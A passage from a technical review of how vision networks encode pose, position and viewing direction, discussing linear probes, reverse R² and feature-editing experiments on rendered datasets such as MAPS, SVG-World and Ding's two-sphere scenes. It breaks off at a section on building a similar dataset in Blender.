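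The networks differ in more than design, though. All the ConvNeXts and transformers in the study score at least 79.7% on ImageNet, and all the older networks score at most 77.7%, so grouping the networks by design also groups them by accuracy. Newer networks are also usually trained for longer and with stronger image alterations, and either could change how a network responds to size or colour.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet both score 69.8% on ImageNet and have similar accuracy on MAPS, yet they differ clearly in how much they depend on background saturation and light power. Comparing two versions of ResNet-50 could help separate the effects of design and training. The version in MAPS scores 76.1% on ImageNet, while the one Bordes and colleagues used scores 81.5% because its training procedure was more modern. If the newer version's results were similar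 to the transformers', training would be the better explanation.

### Tori in the features

MAPS can also be used to study a network's features instead of its answers. In one demonstration, Galella and colleagues rendered a strawberry at 100 azimuths in front of 100 background hues. Both factors are circular, so the settings together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. When they projected middle-layer features into three dimensions, a torus appeared for several networks. Galella and colleagues had reported in an earlier MAPS paper, from 2025, that pretrained networks preserve the shape of such factor spaces, even though the networks never trained on continuous movements.

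A renderer turns neighbouring settings into similar images, so the images already form a torus in pixel space, as long as no two settings look the same. A network keeps that structure unless it does something to destroy it. Only a comparison with the pixels and with an untrained network could show whether training contributed anything.

### Newer networks

All 20 networks in MAPS learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, and none is newer than ConvNeXt. There is some evidence that unusual poses have since become less of a problem. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 ImageNet objects upright and rotated, without backgrounds, and asked people and networks to choose between two labels. On rotated objects, people scored 98.9%, compared with 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both text and images,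 and 70.1% for the best of five large classifiers. GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did markedly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so size and training on language didn't guarantee good performance on unusual poses.

The test was harder than a random sample of poses would have been, because almost half the rotated images were ones that another classifier, EfficientNet, had got wrong, and the wrong label was often the one EfficientNet had given. On the images that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the best of the five reached 82%. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random poses. Inception-v3 failed much more often in the earlier test with vehicles, but those objects were often far away as well as rotated.

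When people saw an image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the classifiers, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recognising an unusual view takes additional processing after the first glance. The classifiers cannot do this because they process each image in a single pass. But people who saw the images briefly also made different mistakes from the classifiers, so the additional processing is not the only difference between them.

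A network that recognizes objects well may still be sensitive to their pose. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026), in *PoseBench*, tested whether 31 frozen networks, including DINOv3 and CLIP, give similar features to similar poses. They used 125 objects, each rendered from 162 directions. For each view, they ranked the other views of the same object by feature similarity, then checked whether the top-ranked views were also the closest in rotation. They counted orientations of a symmetric object that look alike as the same.

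Pose influenced similarity in every family of networks, though to different degrees. Yeasmin and colleagues looked at four depths in each network, and on renders the influence was consistently strongest at an intermediate depth. This suggests that in current networks, as Aubry and Russell found in AlexNet, the last layers respond less to pose than some earlier ones. Like Aubry and Russell's search for the most similar chair, the comparison measures how much pose affects similarity, not how much information about pose a probe could recover.

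The best layer was deeper in the network when the queries were photographs than when they were renders, so a researcher who chooses a layer using only renders may choose the wrong one for photographs. Model size didn't reliably predict performance either. The smallest DINOv3, with 21 million weights, did better on photographs than the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion.

The training method seems to matter more. *PoseBench* found large differences between network families in how well they performed on photographs. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether networks can match the parts of an object across views. The DINO networks were the most stable, and SigLIP2 was much weaker. Running the MAPS regression on these networks would require adding a classifier on top of their features, but the meshes and factors could stay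 the same.

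## SVG-World and what a successful linear probe shows

*PoseBench* measured how strongly an object's pose affects the similarity of a network's features. A linear probe can recover the pose even when pose hardly affects the features. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore object to the common inference that an accurate probe shows a network has organised its features around a factor. They show that probes can be just as accurate on features that aren't organised this way, and propose three further tests.

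### Why random features can be enough

A network with random weights computes many arbitrary functions of the image. With enough of them, a probe can combine arbitrary functions into a useful one. Let ψ(x; w) be the feature that random weights w compute for an image x, and suppose that a factor z equals a weighted average over all possible random weights:

z(x) = E[β(w) ψ(x; w)]

A network with d random features contains d samples of w. A probe that gives feature i the weight β(wᵢ)/d computes the average over those samples, which approaches the true average as d grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most B², the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d. For example, if K²B² = 10, the expected squared error with 1,000 features is at most 0.01 without any training.

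The argument doesn't establish whether a particular network is wide enough. A factor that depends on fine detail may need a very large β, and then 1,000 features are too few. But the effect does occur in networks of ordinary size. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed the upper layers of an untrained AlexNet and an untrained ResNet-50 for the colour, shape and texture of synthetic images. The probes scored well above chance on all three and recovered colour perfectly from some layers. When Hermann and Lampinen trained the networks to name one of the three properties, the other two became harder to recover than before training.

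### What a linear world model is

Kutluozen and colleagues call the strongest form of organisation a linear world model. Rescale the factors so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, and write the features as

h = Wz + b + e

Here Wz + b is the best linear prediction of the features from the factors, and e is what this prediction misses. A network is a linear world model of these factors if e has little variance compared with Wz. In the ideal case e is zero, and the features form a flat copy of the space of factor values. The three tests measure how close a network comes to this:

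- **Reverse R²** is the share of the features' total variance that a linear map from the factors predicts, which makes it a probe in the opposite direction.
- **Spectral concentration** concerns the directions in which the features vary most. With r independent factors, one takes the r directions of largest variance, computes the share of each direction's variance that the factors predict linearly, and averages these shares.
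- **Transfer** is the accuracy of a probe trained on images in one visual style and tested on images in another.

Reverse R² resembles Aubry and Russell's variance split, but it only counts movement of the features along a straight line as a factor changes. Aubry and Russell averaged the features separately for each factor value, so their split counts movement along any path.

The idea of reversing the prediction comes from neuroscience. Brain-Score and similar benchmarks use a network's features to predict the activity of recorded neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used the neurons to predict the features instead. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons couldn't predict many of the networks' features, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Between two monkeys, predictions worked about equally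 well in both directions, so the mismatch is between networks and brains, and the usual one-way test doesn't detect it.

### A worked example and a ceiling

Suppose two of a network's features equal position and size, each with variance 1. The network's other features are uncorrelated with both and have a total variance of 8. A probe can copy the first two features, so its R² is 1. Reverse R² is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2.

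How bad a score of 0.2 is depends on how the other variance is spread out. The prediction is a linear function of r factors, so it can only vary in r directions. In those directions it can't have more variance than the features themselves, and no r directions contain more of the features' variance than the r largest ones. Reverse R² therefore has a ceiling:

C = (variance in the r largest directions) / (total variance)

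The table shows two ways to distribute the 8 units of other variance:

| Other features | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with variance 4 each | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 0 |
| 16, with variance 0.5 each | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 1 |

Position and size are a minor part of what the first network encodes. In the second network, they are the two largest directions in the representation, though it also has many smaller ones. Neither network is a linear world model, but the second is much closer to being organised by these two factors.

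Two quantities can also be uncorrelated even when one determines the other. For example, if position z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, then z² is uncorrelated with z. A feature equal to z² therefore counts against the network in the same way as one unrelated to position.

### Checking the tests in a simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a simulation with two factors and no images. A set of 256 fixed random cosine waves turns the factors into a tangled input, which a small network maps to up to 1,024 features. With all 1,024 features, probes score 1.00 whether or not the network has been trained. Reverse R² is about 0.2 for random weights and 0.78 for a network trained to report the factors. It rises to 0.99 if training also penalises large weights. They suggest that reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights, so the penalty pushes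 the network to give the factors more variance.

The random network scores surprisingly well on the other measures. Its two largest directions contain only about 25% of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is already about 80% of the maximum possible. Its spectral concentration is 0.71, and a probe trained on the middle of the factor range still scores 0.89 outside it. Part of the reason is that the factors linearly explain a quarter of the variance of the input cosine waves. The tests can therefore give high scores for structure that was already in the input.

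### The same scenes in two styles

To apply the tests to real vision networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a program that draws 2D scenes as vector graphics. Each scene contains four people and two animals. Twenty numbers vary between scenes: two position coordinates for each of the six figures, and a facing direction and a skin hue for each person. The program draws the same layouts in two styles. AquaWorld has a dolphin and a turtle, and WestWorld has a brown horse and a white one. Each style has 10,000 images.

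The program rounds each facing value to one of four directions, so an image shows only which quarter of the range the value came from. Even a perfect probe would score at most 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94 on facing. The main analysis uses only the 12 position coordinates, which don't have this problem.

Each figure also appears only in its own lane of the image, so it is always clear which figure a position belongs to. In an earlier version of the benchmark, two cartoon faces could appear anywhere in the image, and probes had to recover the properties of each. Even with a trained network, no property reached an R² much above 0.45. SVG-World's high probe scores therefore don't show that a network can keep the properties of different objects separate.

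### Trained and untrained networks on SVG-World

The main network is DINOv3-B/16, a medium-sized transformer that summarises each image in 768 numbers. Its probe R² is 0.88. The same network with random weights reaches 0.33, or 0.66 with a tuned penalty, so training the network improves the probe only moderately. Training has a much larger effect on reverse R², which is 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. Tuning the penalty barely changes either reverse R² figure.

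The table gives results for seven networks with tuned penalties, averaged over the two styles. DeiT is a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each cell gives the trained network's result first, then the untrained network's. The transfer column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe was trained on the other style. The last row gives results from the same analysis of the images themselves, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

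| Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 38% / 4% | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, medium | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 31% / 4% | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 26% / 5% | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 35% / 5% | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 27% / 4% | 0.26 / 0.02 |
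| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 27% / 4% | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 55% / 49% | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 42% | – |

In all six transformers, the positions account for a far larger share of the variance after training than before, but that share is at most 38% of each network's ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training adds structure to these networks without making them linear world models. Spectral concentration supports this conclusion, since it is 0.26 for the trained medium DINOv3 and 0.03 for the untrained one. In AquaWorld, the trained network's 17 largest directions contain 90% of the variance that the positions predict, compared with the 55 to 59 largest in untrained versions.

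Within the DINOv3 family, the large model gives better probe scores than the small one, but the positions explain less of its variance. This makes sense if larger networks encode more about an image. The result also means reverse R² shouldn't be read as a measure of quality.

A linear probe on tiny images recovers the positions better than a probe on any of the networks, probably because each figure stays in a narrow lane, where a weighted sum of pixel values can track it. Reverse R² is also about the same for the pixels as for the trained DINOv3. An untrained transformer dilutes the position information in the image, while the trained one has about as much of it as the image did. So the tenfold gap between trained and untrained networks doesn't show that training organised the features around position any more than the pixels already were.

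The program adds no noise, so the 20 varying numbers determine each image and therefore every feature. The roughly 80% of variance that the positions do not predict must come from facing direction and skin hue, from nonlinear effects of position, or from interactions such as one figure partly covering another. A network that encoded all 20 numbers linearly, and nothing else, would still score below 1. Re-rendering the scenes with facing and hue held fixed would show how much of the shortfall they cause.

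### Do the probes transfer?

For the main transfer result, Kutluozen and colleagues summarized each image differently, by averaging DINOv3's features over all patches. When they trained and tested the probe on the same style, its predictions had a mean correlation of 0.91 with the true positions for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. When they tested it on the other style, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23. They used correlation as the score because the two styles produce features of different magnitudes, which makes uncorrected predictions on the other style far too large or too small and gives a raw R² of −58.8.

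The gap between the trained and untrained networks is about the same within a style (0.41) and across styles (0.42), which the paper takes as evidence that training's contribution doesn't depend on style. That seems too generous, because both networks' correlations fall by more than 0.25 across styles. The trained network's squared correlation, which is closer to a share of variance, falls from about 0.83 to 0.42. So the probe directions are partly shared between styles and partly specific to each.

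Animal positions are better evidence. They transfer with a correlation of about 0.76 in the trained network and roughly zero in the untrained one, although a dolphin and a horse look very different. But the table shows that transfer doesn't always separate trained networks from untrained ones. For CLIP the two are nearly equal, and the untrained ResNet-50 transfers better than the trained one. (Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main counts because its untrained version uses normalisation settings that no data has calibrated.)

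### dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D

On the older datasets, untrained networks often have the higher reverse R². This table has the same format, and MPI3D here means the realistic renders of the robot arm:

| Dataset | Network | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 11% / 74% |
| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 25% / 20% |
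| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 15% / 72% |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 25% / 91% |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 53% / 42% |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 41% / 9% |

An untrained DINOv3 would look like a good model of dSprites by the reverse test, even though a probe can recover very little from it. Most of the variance in its features lies in about two directions. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that a few factors, such as colour and size, drive most of the pixel variation in simple renders, and that they also drive most of the variation in a random network's features if those features stay close to the input. On 3D Shapes, where the wall and floor fill much of the picture, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84.

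For dSprites the pixels score only 0.21, so that can't be the full explanation. Overall brightness may explain the rest. The image gets brighter as the white shape grows against the black background, so features that mostly follow brightness would be easy to predict from size. This would also fit the probe score of 0.16, because a network that encoded only size would average at most 0.2 across the five targets (size, two coordinates, and the cosine and sine of orientation).

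Kutluozen and colleagues also held out half of the combinations of two factors on each dataset and tested the probes on them. The scores were almost the same as on a random split for both trained and untrained networks. Each factor value still occurred in training with half of the other factor's values, so this was a mild test of new combinations.

Reverse R² depends on how the researcher codes a factor, even when the network stays the same. Suppose a network has two features, cos θ and sin θ, where the angle θ is spread evenly over the full circle. If the researcher codes the angle as a cosine and a sine, these predict both features perfectly and reverse R² is 1. If the researcher codes it as a plain number from 0° to 360°, that number is uncorrelated with the cosine and explains about 61% of the variance of the sine, so reverse R² is only 0.30.

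The way factors are coded can also change whether a real network scores higher trained or untrained. On 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3's reverse R² is 0.56 below the untrained one's when cyclic factors such as hue are coded as cosine and sine, but 0.08 above it when they are coded as plain numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues tried three codings, and in four of the table's six pairings of network and dataset, the same version scored higher under all three. The exceptions were DINOv3 on 3D Shapes and CLIP on MPI3D.

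This helps reconcile their results with those of Uselis and colleagues, whose sums of averages explained more of the variance in trained networks than in a random one. Averaging does not require factors to be coded as numbers and allows curved paths, and their rescaling stops one or two dominant directions from inflating the random network's score. The paths are often curved, since the vectors for an ordered factor such as position typically span up to four dimensions, whereas a straight line would need only one.

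### Photographs of faces

Kutluozen and colleagues also ran a check on photographs, using 20,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The numbers used to code a yes-or-no attribute don't matter, because any two codings are linear functions of each other. Trained DINOv3 and CLIP networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%. Spectral concentration was 0.15 to 0.17 for the trained networks and 0.02 to 0.03 for the untrained ones.

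The results on the CelebA photographs therefore match those on SVG-World rather than those on dSprites or 3D Shapes, which suggests that the results reversed on the latter two because those datasets are simple. The match is only rough, since human annotators supplied the CelebA labels and nobody controlled the correlations between attributes. The comparison with raw pixels, which changed the interpretation of the SVG-World results, covers only the rendered datasets.

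### When the tests miss a factor

Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the three tests alongside probe scores, but they also list cases in which a network encodes a factor well and still gets a low score. One is a factor encoded along a curve, like the angle above. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, found a similar problem with camera movement through real rooms. In the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3, images from nearby camera poses tend to be neighbours, about as reliably as in networks trained on 3D geometry. Yet a single linear map from the change in features to the change in pose had a negative R². The features did contain information about pose, since a small nonlinear network could transform them enough for a linear map to work, but the same movement shifted them in different directions in different places.

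Reverse R² also gives little weight to factors in low-variance directions, even if the network relies on them. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated function. Although the network was correct on both for all new examples, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%.

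Linear probes can also fail on features that are linear in the factors. One example is a single feature h = z₁ − z₂, where each factor is 0 or 1 and at most one of them is 1. The factors determine the feature, so reverse R² is 1. The feature also determines the factors, since 1 means z₁ is on, −1 means z₂ is on and 0 means neither is. But recovering z₁ requires sending 1 to 1 but both 0 and −1 to 0, which no linear map can do. If the three cases are equally common, the best linear probe for z₁ has an R² of 0.75.

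This can happen whenever a network has superposition, meaning it packs more factors into its features than it has dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover a million possible concepts when 100 are present at a time. A nonlinear method that exploits this sparsity needs about 920, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. Rendered datasets with a handful of factors are far from this scale, but a network trained on photographs has to encode many more factors, and a probe may miss some of them for this reason.

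## Two spheres at fixed pixels and the encoding of viewing direction

A probe can also be accurate because the factor it predicts is easy to work out from something simpler in the image. For example, when a camera moves around two objects, they shift in the picture, so a probe could predict the camera's direction from their positions alone. Ding removed this confound by rendering scenes in which the camera moves but the centres of the two objects stay at the same pixels.

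### How the spheres stay in place

Each of the 48 scenes has a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, lit by one lamp. For every camera position, the renderer solves for the camera's three orientation angles and its focal length (how far it zooms in) so that the centre of the red sphere lands on one fixed pixel and the centre of the blue sphere lands on another at the same height in the picture. The two coordinates of each pixel give four conditions, matching the four numbers the renderer can adjust.

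A network therefore has to infer direction from size, shading, shadows and the floor. Zooming in enlarges both spheres equally, so if the blue sphere is 1.5 times as far away as the red one, it is still about two thirds as wide in the picture. The floor also tilts, because the camera has to roll to keep the spheres level. Normally, a camera looking down on the pair would show the nearer sphere lower in the picture. From behind the pair, the camera has to be upside down to keep the red sphere on the left. Fixing the centres removes the spheres' positions in the picture as a clue to direction, but adds the tilt of the whole picture as a new one.

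The label α is the camera's horizontal viewing direction. It is 0° when the camera looks perpendicular to the line between the spheres, and 90° when it looks along that line from the red sphere towards the blue one.

In each scene the camera follows six circles and four ellipses, with 14 views on each. Seen from above, the circles pass through the centres of both spheres, while the ellipses are centred on the midpoint between them. Ding fitted all probes on the circles of 33 scenes, used 7 scenes to choose layers and settings, and kept 8 for testing. Ding used the ellipses only for testing.

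The eight frozen networks include four diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Three of these are transformers (PixArt-α, SD3 and DiT-XL/2), and the fourth is the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. The others are DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The diffusion models received each render with some noise added, as in their training. Ding averaged each network's features over a small square inside each sphere's outline, so the probes did not directly receive features from the floor or the shadows.

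### One plane for all scenes

Let a and b be the features of the red and the blue sphere, and h = a − b their difference. For each path through a scene, Ding subtracted the average of h over the path's views. What remains, h̃, is the part that changes as the camera moves. The shared-plane model is

h̃(α) ≈ w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α

where the vectors w₁ and w₂ are the same for every scene. As α goes through a full turn, the right-hand side traces a closed curve in the plane that w₁ and w₂ span. The score is the share of the variance of h̃ in the test scenes that the model explains. Like the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues, it measures how well the factor predicts the features.

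In PixArt-α, the plane explains 71% of the variance at the best block (one of the transformer's repeated stages). It explains 30% at the network's input and less than 50% up to block 5, then jumps at block 6. The 71% figure depends on subtracting the averages. Without that step, a comparable model for the two spheres' features explains only 14%, because most of the variance is between scenes.

A plane within a single scene would not be surprising, because almost any feature that changes smoothly over a full turn has a component that varies once per turn. For example, if a feature only follows the brightness of a sphere, and that brightness varies as cos α + 0.5 cos 2α, the first term has a variance of 1/2 and the second 1/8, so the plane model explains 80% of the variance. But if the brightness peaked at 0° in half of the scenes and at 180° in the other half, the best shared w₁ would be zero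 and the model would explain none of the variance. A shared plane therefore shows that the features change with direction in much the same way in every scene, even though the scenes differ in the size and spacing of the spheres and in the lamp's direction relative to them.

This still doesn't prove that a network has an abstract notion of angle. As Ding points out, any image cue that varies with α in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane. The relative size of the spheres is probably one such cue, since the red sphere looks larger when the camera points from red towards blue and smaller from the opposite side.

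Ding also calls the plane relational because a plane fitted to one sphere's features alone explains just 5% of the variance. That is hard to reconcile with the 47% reported for both spheres' features side by side. The regression treats each feature separately, so the 47% must be a weighted average of the percentages explained for the red sphere and the blue sphere, and at least one of these must be 47% or higher. Taking the difference does make the plane clearer, but a single sphere's features also seem to vary with direction.

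### Near and far from the training cameras

To compare the networks with simpler measurements, Ding fitted a second kind of probe, which predicts cos α and sin α from the features of one image without subtracting any averages. The two predictions give an angle, and the score is the mean distance between that angle and the true α, which is 90° for guessing.

The first baseline is a probe on the network's input. The second uses measurements of the image, without a vision network. Ding used the renderer's exact masks of the spheres and shadows to compute each sphere's area and centre and each shadow's area, offset and shape. A small neural network then learned to predict α from these numbers.

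The 448 test views on the ellipses fall into three groups by their distance to the nearest training camera, measured in units of the gap between the spheres' centres. The 200 views closer than 0.25 count as within coverage, the 203 at least 0.5 away count as outside it, and the other 45 lie in between.

The gap in coverage comes from the shape of the circles. If the spheres are 3 units apart, the largest circle extends almost 11 units in front of the pair but only 0.2 behind it, and even the smallest extends 0.7 behind. The ellipses extend 3 to 6 units behind. A probe's training data therefore includes views from behind the pair, but only from very close.

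The table gives the share of variance that each network's best plane explains, and the errors in degrees:

| Predictor | Plane R² | Within coverage | Outside coverage | Probe on input, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.71 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 30.6 |
| SD3 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 40.1 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.68 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 20.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 28.6 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 |
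| MAE | 0.53 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| SigLIP | 0.41 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| Measurements, small network | – | 2.4 | 63.4 | – |

Within coverage, where training and test cameras come from the same range, the measurements alone do as well as the vision networks. An ordinary test therefore couldn't have shown whether the networks encode more than a few sizes and shadows. Outside coverage, the error from the measurements rises to 63°, while the error for seven of the eight networks stays between 6° and 8°. The eighth, SD3, reaches 22° even though it has the strongest plane, so a strong plane doesn't guarantee that a probe will extrapolate.

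The last block never gave the best readout of viewing direction, which fits the finding by Yeasmin and colleagues that pose is clearest at intermediate depths.

Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe networks that rely on such measurements in *The 3D-PC*. They placed a green camera and a red ball in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and asked whether the ball was visible from the green camera. After training, many networks came close to human accuracy, which was 87%. They then kept the viewpoint fixed and moved the ball and the green camera so that the line of sight between them was blocked and cleared again. People still scored 87%, but the networks fell to chance. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the networks had relied on the objects' sizes and locations.

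Ding's comparison is good evidence that the networks' features contain more than the listed measurements. It is weaker evidence that the features contain viewing direction itself, because the measurements leave out shading and the pattern of the floor. A baseline with those cues might extrapolate too. Ding also didn't test untrained networks, which would have been a stricter baseline than the input. With eight test scenes, small differences between the networks mean little.

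### Cylinders, cubes and scanned objects

Ding rendered the same camera positions again with other objects, lamps, colours and floors. Each cell of this table gives the error within coverage, then outside it:

| Scenes | PixArt-α | DINOv2 | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 4.5 / 6.5 | 2.6 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 63.4 |
| Lamp position varies | 6.1 / 8.1 | 2.4 / 6.9 | 3.7 / 67.5 |
| Object colours vary | 9.8 / 11.8 | 2.8 / 6.0 | 2.4 / 63.4 |
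| Floor varies | 9.7 / 39.8 | 5.6 / 16.7 | 2.4 / 63.4 |
| Cylinders | 3.0 / 67.8 | 1.2 / 54.6 | 2.6 / 86.5 |
| Cubes aligned with the pair | 3.5 / 34.3 | 2.3 / 69.5 | 3.6 / 67.6 |
| Cubes aligned with the world | 4.1 / 9.8 | 2.5 / 31.7 | 4.3 / 79.1 |
| Shape, colour, floor and lamp vary | 17.1 / 58.5 | 6.5 / 34.3 | 8.2 / 76.5 |
| Scanned real objects | 22.7 / 94.4 | 10.4 / 47.5 | 49.4 / 42.2 |

The probes fail outside coverage on cylinders and on cubes whose faces line up with the pair. Ding attributes this to a cue in these shapes that tracks direction only within coverage. For example, how much of a cylinder's top is visible depends on the camera's elevation, which correlates with direction on the training circles. That correlation fails outside coverage, where every test view has an elevation not found in any training view within 10° of its α. Cubes aligned with the world sit at a different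 angle to the pair in each scene, so their faces can't serve as a cue, and PixArt-α's probe extrapolates well on them.

If this is right, the failures come from the probe's training images, and the features may still encode viewing direction. But coverage and elevation change together in these data, so Ding can't separate their effects. Rendering images in which the camera's height varies independently of its direction could also remove this confound.

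The plane itself changes less than one would expect from the errors. Ding measured the overlap between PixArt-α's plane for spheres and its plane for each variant, on a scale where 1 means the planes are identical. The overlap is 0.98 when the floor varies, 0.90 when the lamp does, about 0.65 to 0.7 for cylinders and cubes, and 0.48 for new colours. Two random planes in a 1,000-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.002.

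For scanned household objects, the best shared plane explains only 14% of the variance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% to 8% in the other networks. Within a single scene, however, a plane fitted to PixArt-α's features explains about a quarter of the variance on a circle left out of the fit. So each pair of objects has its own plane. One likely reason is that Ding rotated every object by a random angle. Unlike a sphere, a shoe looks different from the front and the back, so features that follow its appearance peak at a different α in each scene, as in the brightness example above.

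Probes can still work without a shared plane. On the scanned objects, the probe for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an error of about 7° within coverage and 14° outside it, and the probe for MAE has errors of 12° and 22°. Both are clearly more accurate than the measurements, but outside coverage the probes for PixArt-α and SD3 do worse than guessing.

The 33 training scenes may be too few for objects this varied. When shape, colour, floor and lamp all varied, adding new versions of the training scenes to bring the total to 132 cut PixArt-α's error from 21° to 11° on the circles, but only from 36° to 32° on the ellipses.

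For camera movement in the real rooms of *SeeSE3*, the small nonlinear network of Chen and colleagues reached an R² of about 0.65 with DINOv2, averaged over three rooms. When they tested the network on 31 new rooms, R² was above zero in about 18% of them after training on 5 rooms, and in half of them after training on 200. A code for direction that holds across real scenes may therefore exist in a curved form that a plane can't capture.

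### Removing and rewriting the plane

Ding also tested whether PixArt-α uses its plane. A transformer keeps a separate feature vector, called a token, for each small patch of the image. At block 6, where the plane is strongest, Ding took the tokens inside the two spheres' squares and replaced their coordinates in the plane with the training average. Ding then tried to read α from later blocks, using probes fitted on unedited features.

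At block 7, the error rose from 7° to 37°. Removing six other directions that together carry at least as much variance raised it only to 9°, although this changed the network's noise prediction almost four times as much. Later blocks therefore get much of their information about viewing direction from the plane. They also have another source, because the error fell back to 15° by block 12 and 13° at the last block. The floor and the shadows are a plausible source, since Ding left their tokens unedited and later blocks can pass information from them to the spheres.

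Writing a new direction into the plane works less well than erasing the old one. Ding shifted the coordinates to those of the opposite direction, α + 180°. At block 7, the probe's predictions were about 90° from both the old and new directions, and by the last block they were within 29° of the old one. A shift of the same size in a random plane also raised the error at block 7 to 27°, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the features, regardless of the plane.

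To test whether the plane controls the generated picture, Ding took 16 test renders and computed the noisy image from which PixArt-α should regenerate each one. The model reproduced eight faithfully. Ding generated these eight again, this time setting the viewing direction encoded in the plane 90° or 180° away from the original, at blocks 2 to 12 and in every step. The spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture changed, but the view turned by only 2° on average and never by more than about 7°. A true 90° turn would typically have reduced the ratio of the blue sphere's area to the red sphere's to 39% of its original value, but in the edited pictures the ratio rose by about 7%.

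In another attempt, Ding adjusted the noisy image itself to make the probe's output match the requested direction. This could bring the output to within 10° of the target, but the model only recoloured the spheres. They make up 5% of the image but received 42% of the adjustment, because the probe uses only their tokens. Recolouring two spheres changes the probe's output more easily than redrawing the perspective of the whole floor.

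Ding concludes that direction can be readable from a few tokens even when those tokens do not control the viewpoint, which depends on evidence spread over the whole scene. Two studies that edited features across the whole image are consistent with this. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used a probe for the foreground object in Stable Diffusion. They changed the features until the probe's output placed the object in a new position, and the generated object tended to move there. The median overlap between the requested and generated outlines was 0.69 out of 1, compared with 0.46 without the edit.

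In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on simulated clips of a rolling ball. They then shifted the features of three video diffusion models towards "rolling right" while the models generated clips in which the ball would otherwise roll left. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than a written instruction did. The method worked only when every token had its own direction, and adding one vector to all tokens had no useful effect. Ding's edit resembled the single-vector version, since it applied one shift to all the tokens of a sphere.

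The starting point also differed. Both successful studies started from random noise and made their edits early in the generation. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that later edits couldn't move the object effectively. Ding started from noisy images computed from the original renders. These images contained enough of the original view for the model to reproduce it, so the viewpoint may have been settled before the first edit. Repeating the experiment from random noise, with edits to the floor and shadows as well as the spheres, would show which of these differences matters.

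## How to build such a dataset in Blender

Some of the doubtful results so far come from choices made before rendering began. For example, Ding's training cameras never went far behind the spheres, and the wide range of distances in MAPS helped make distance the most important factor. To see where such choices come up, suppose a researcher wants to know how classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 respond to pose and light, and whether their features contain depth. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The researcher renders the same classes at the same size in Blender. This dataset is hypothetical, and its settings are suggestions.

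### Finding and preparing the meshes

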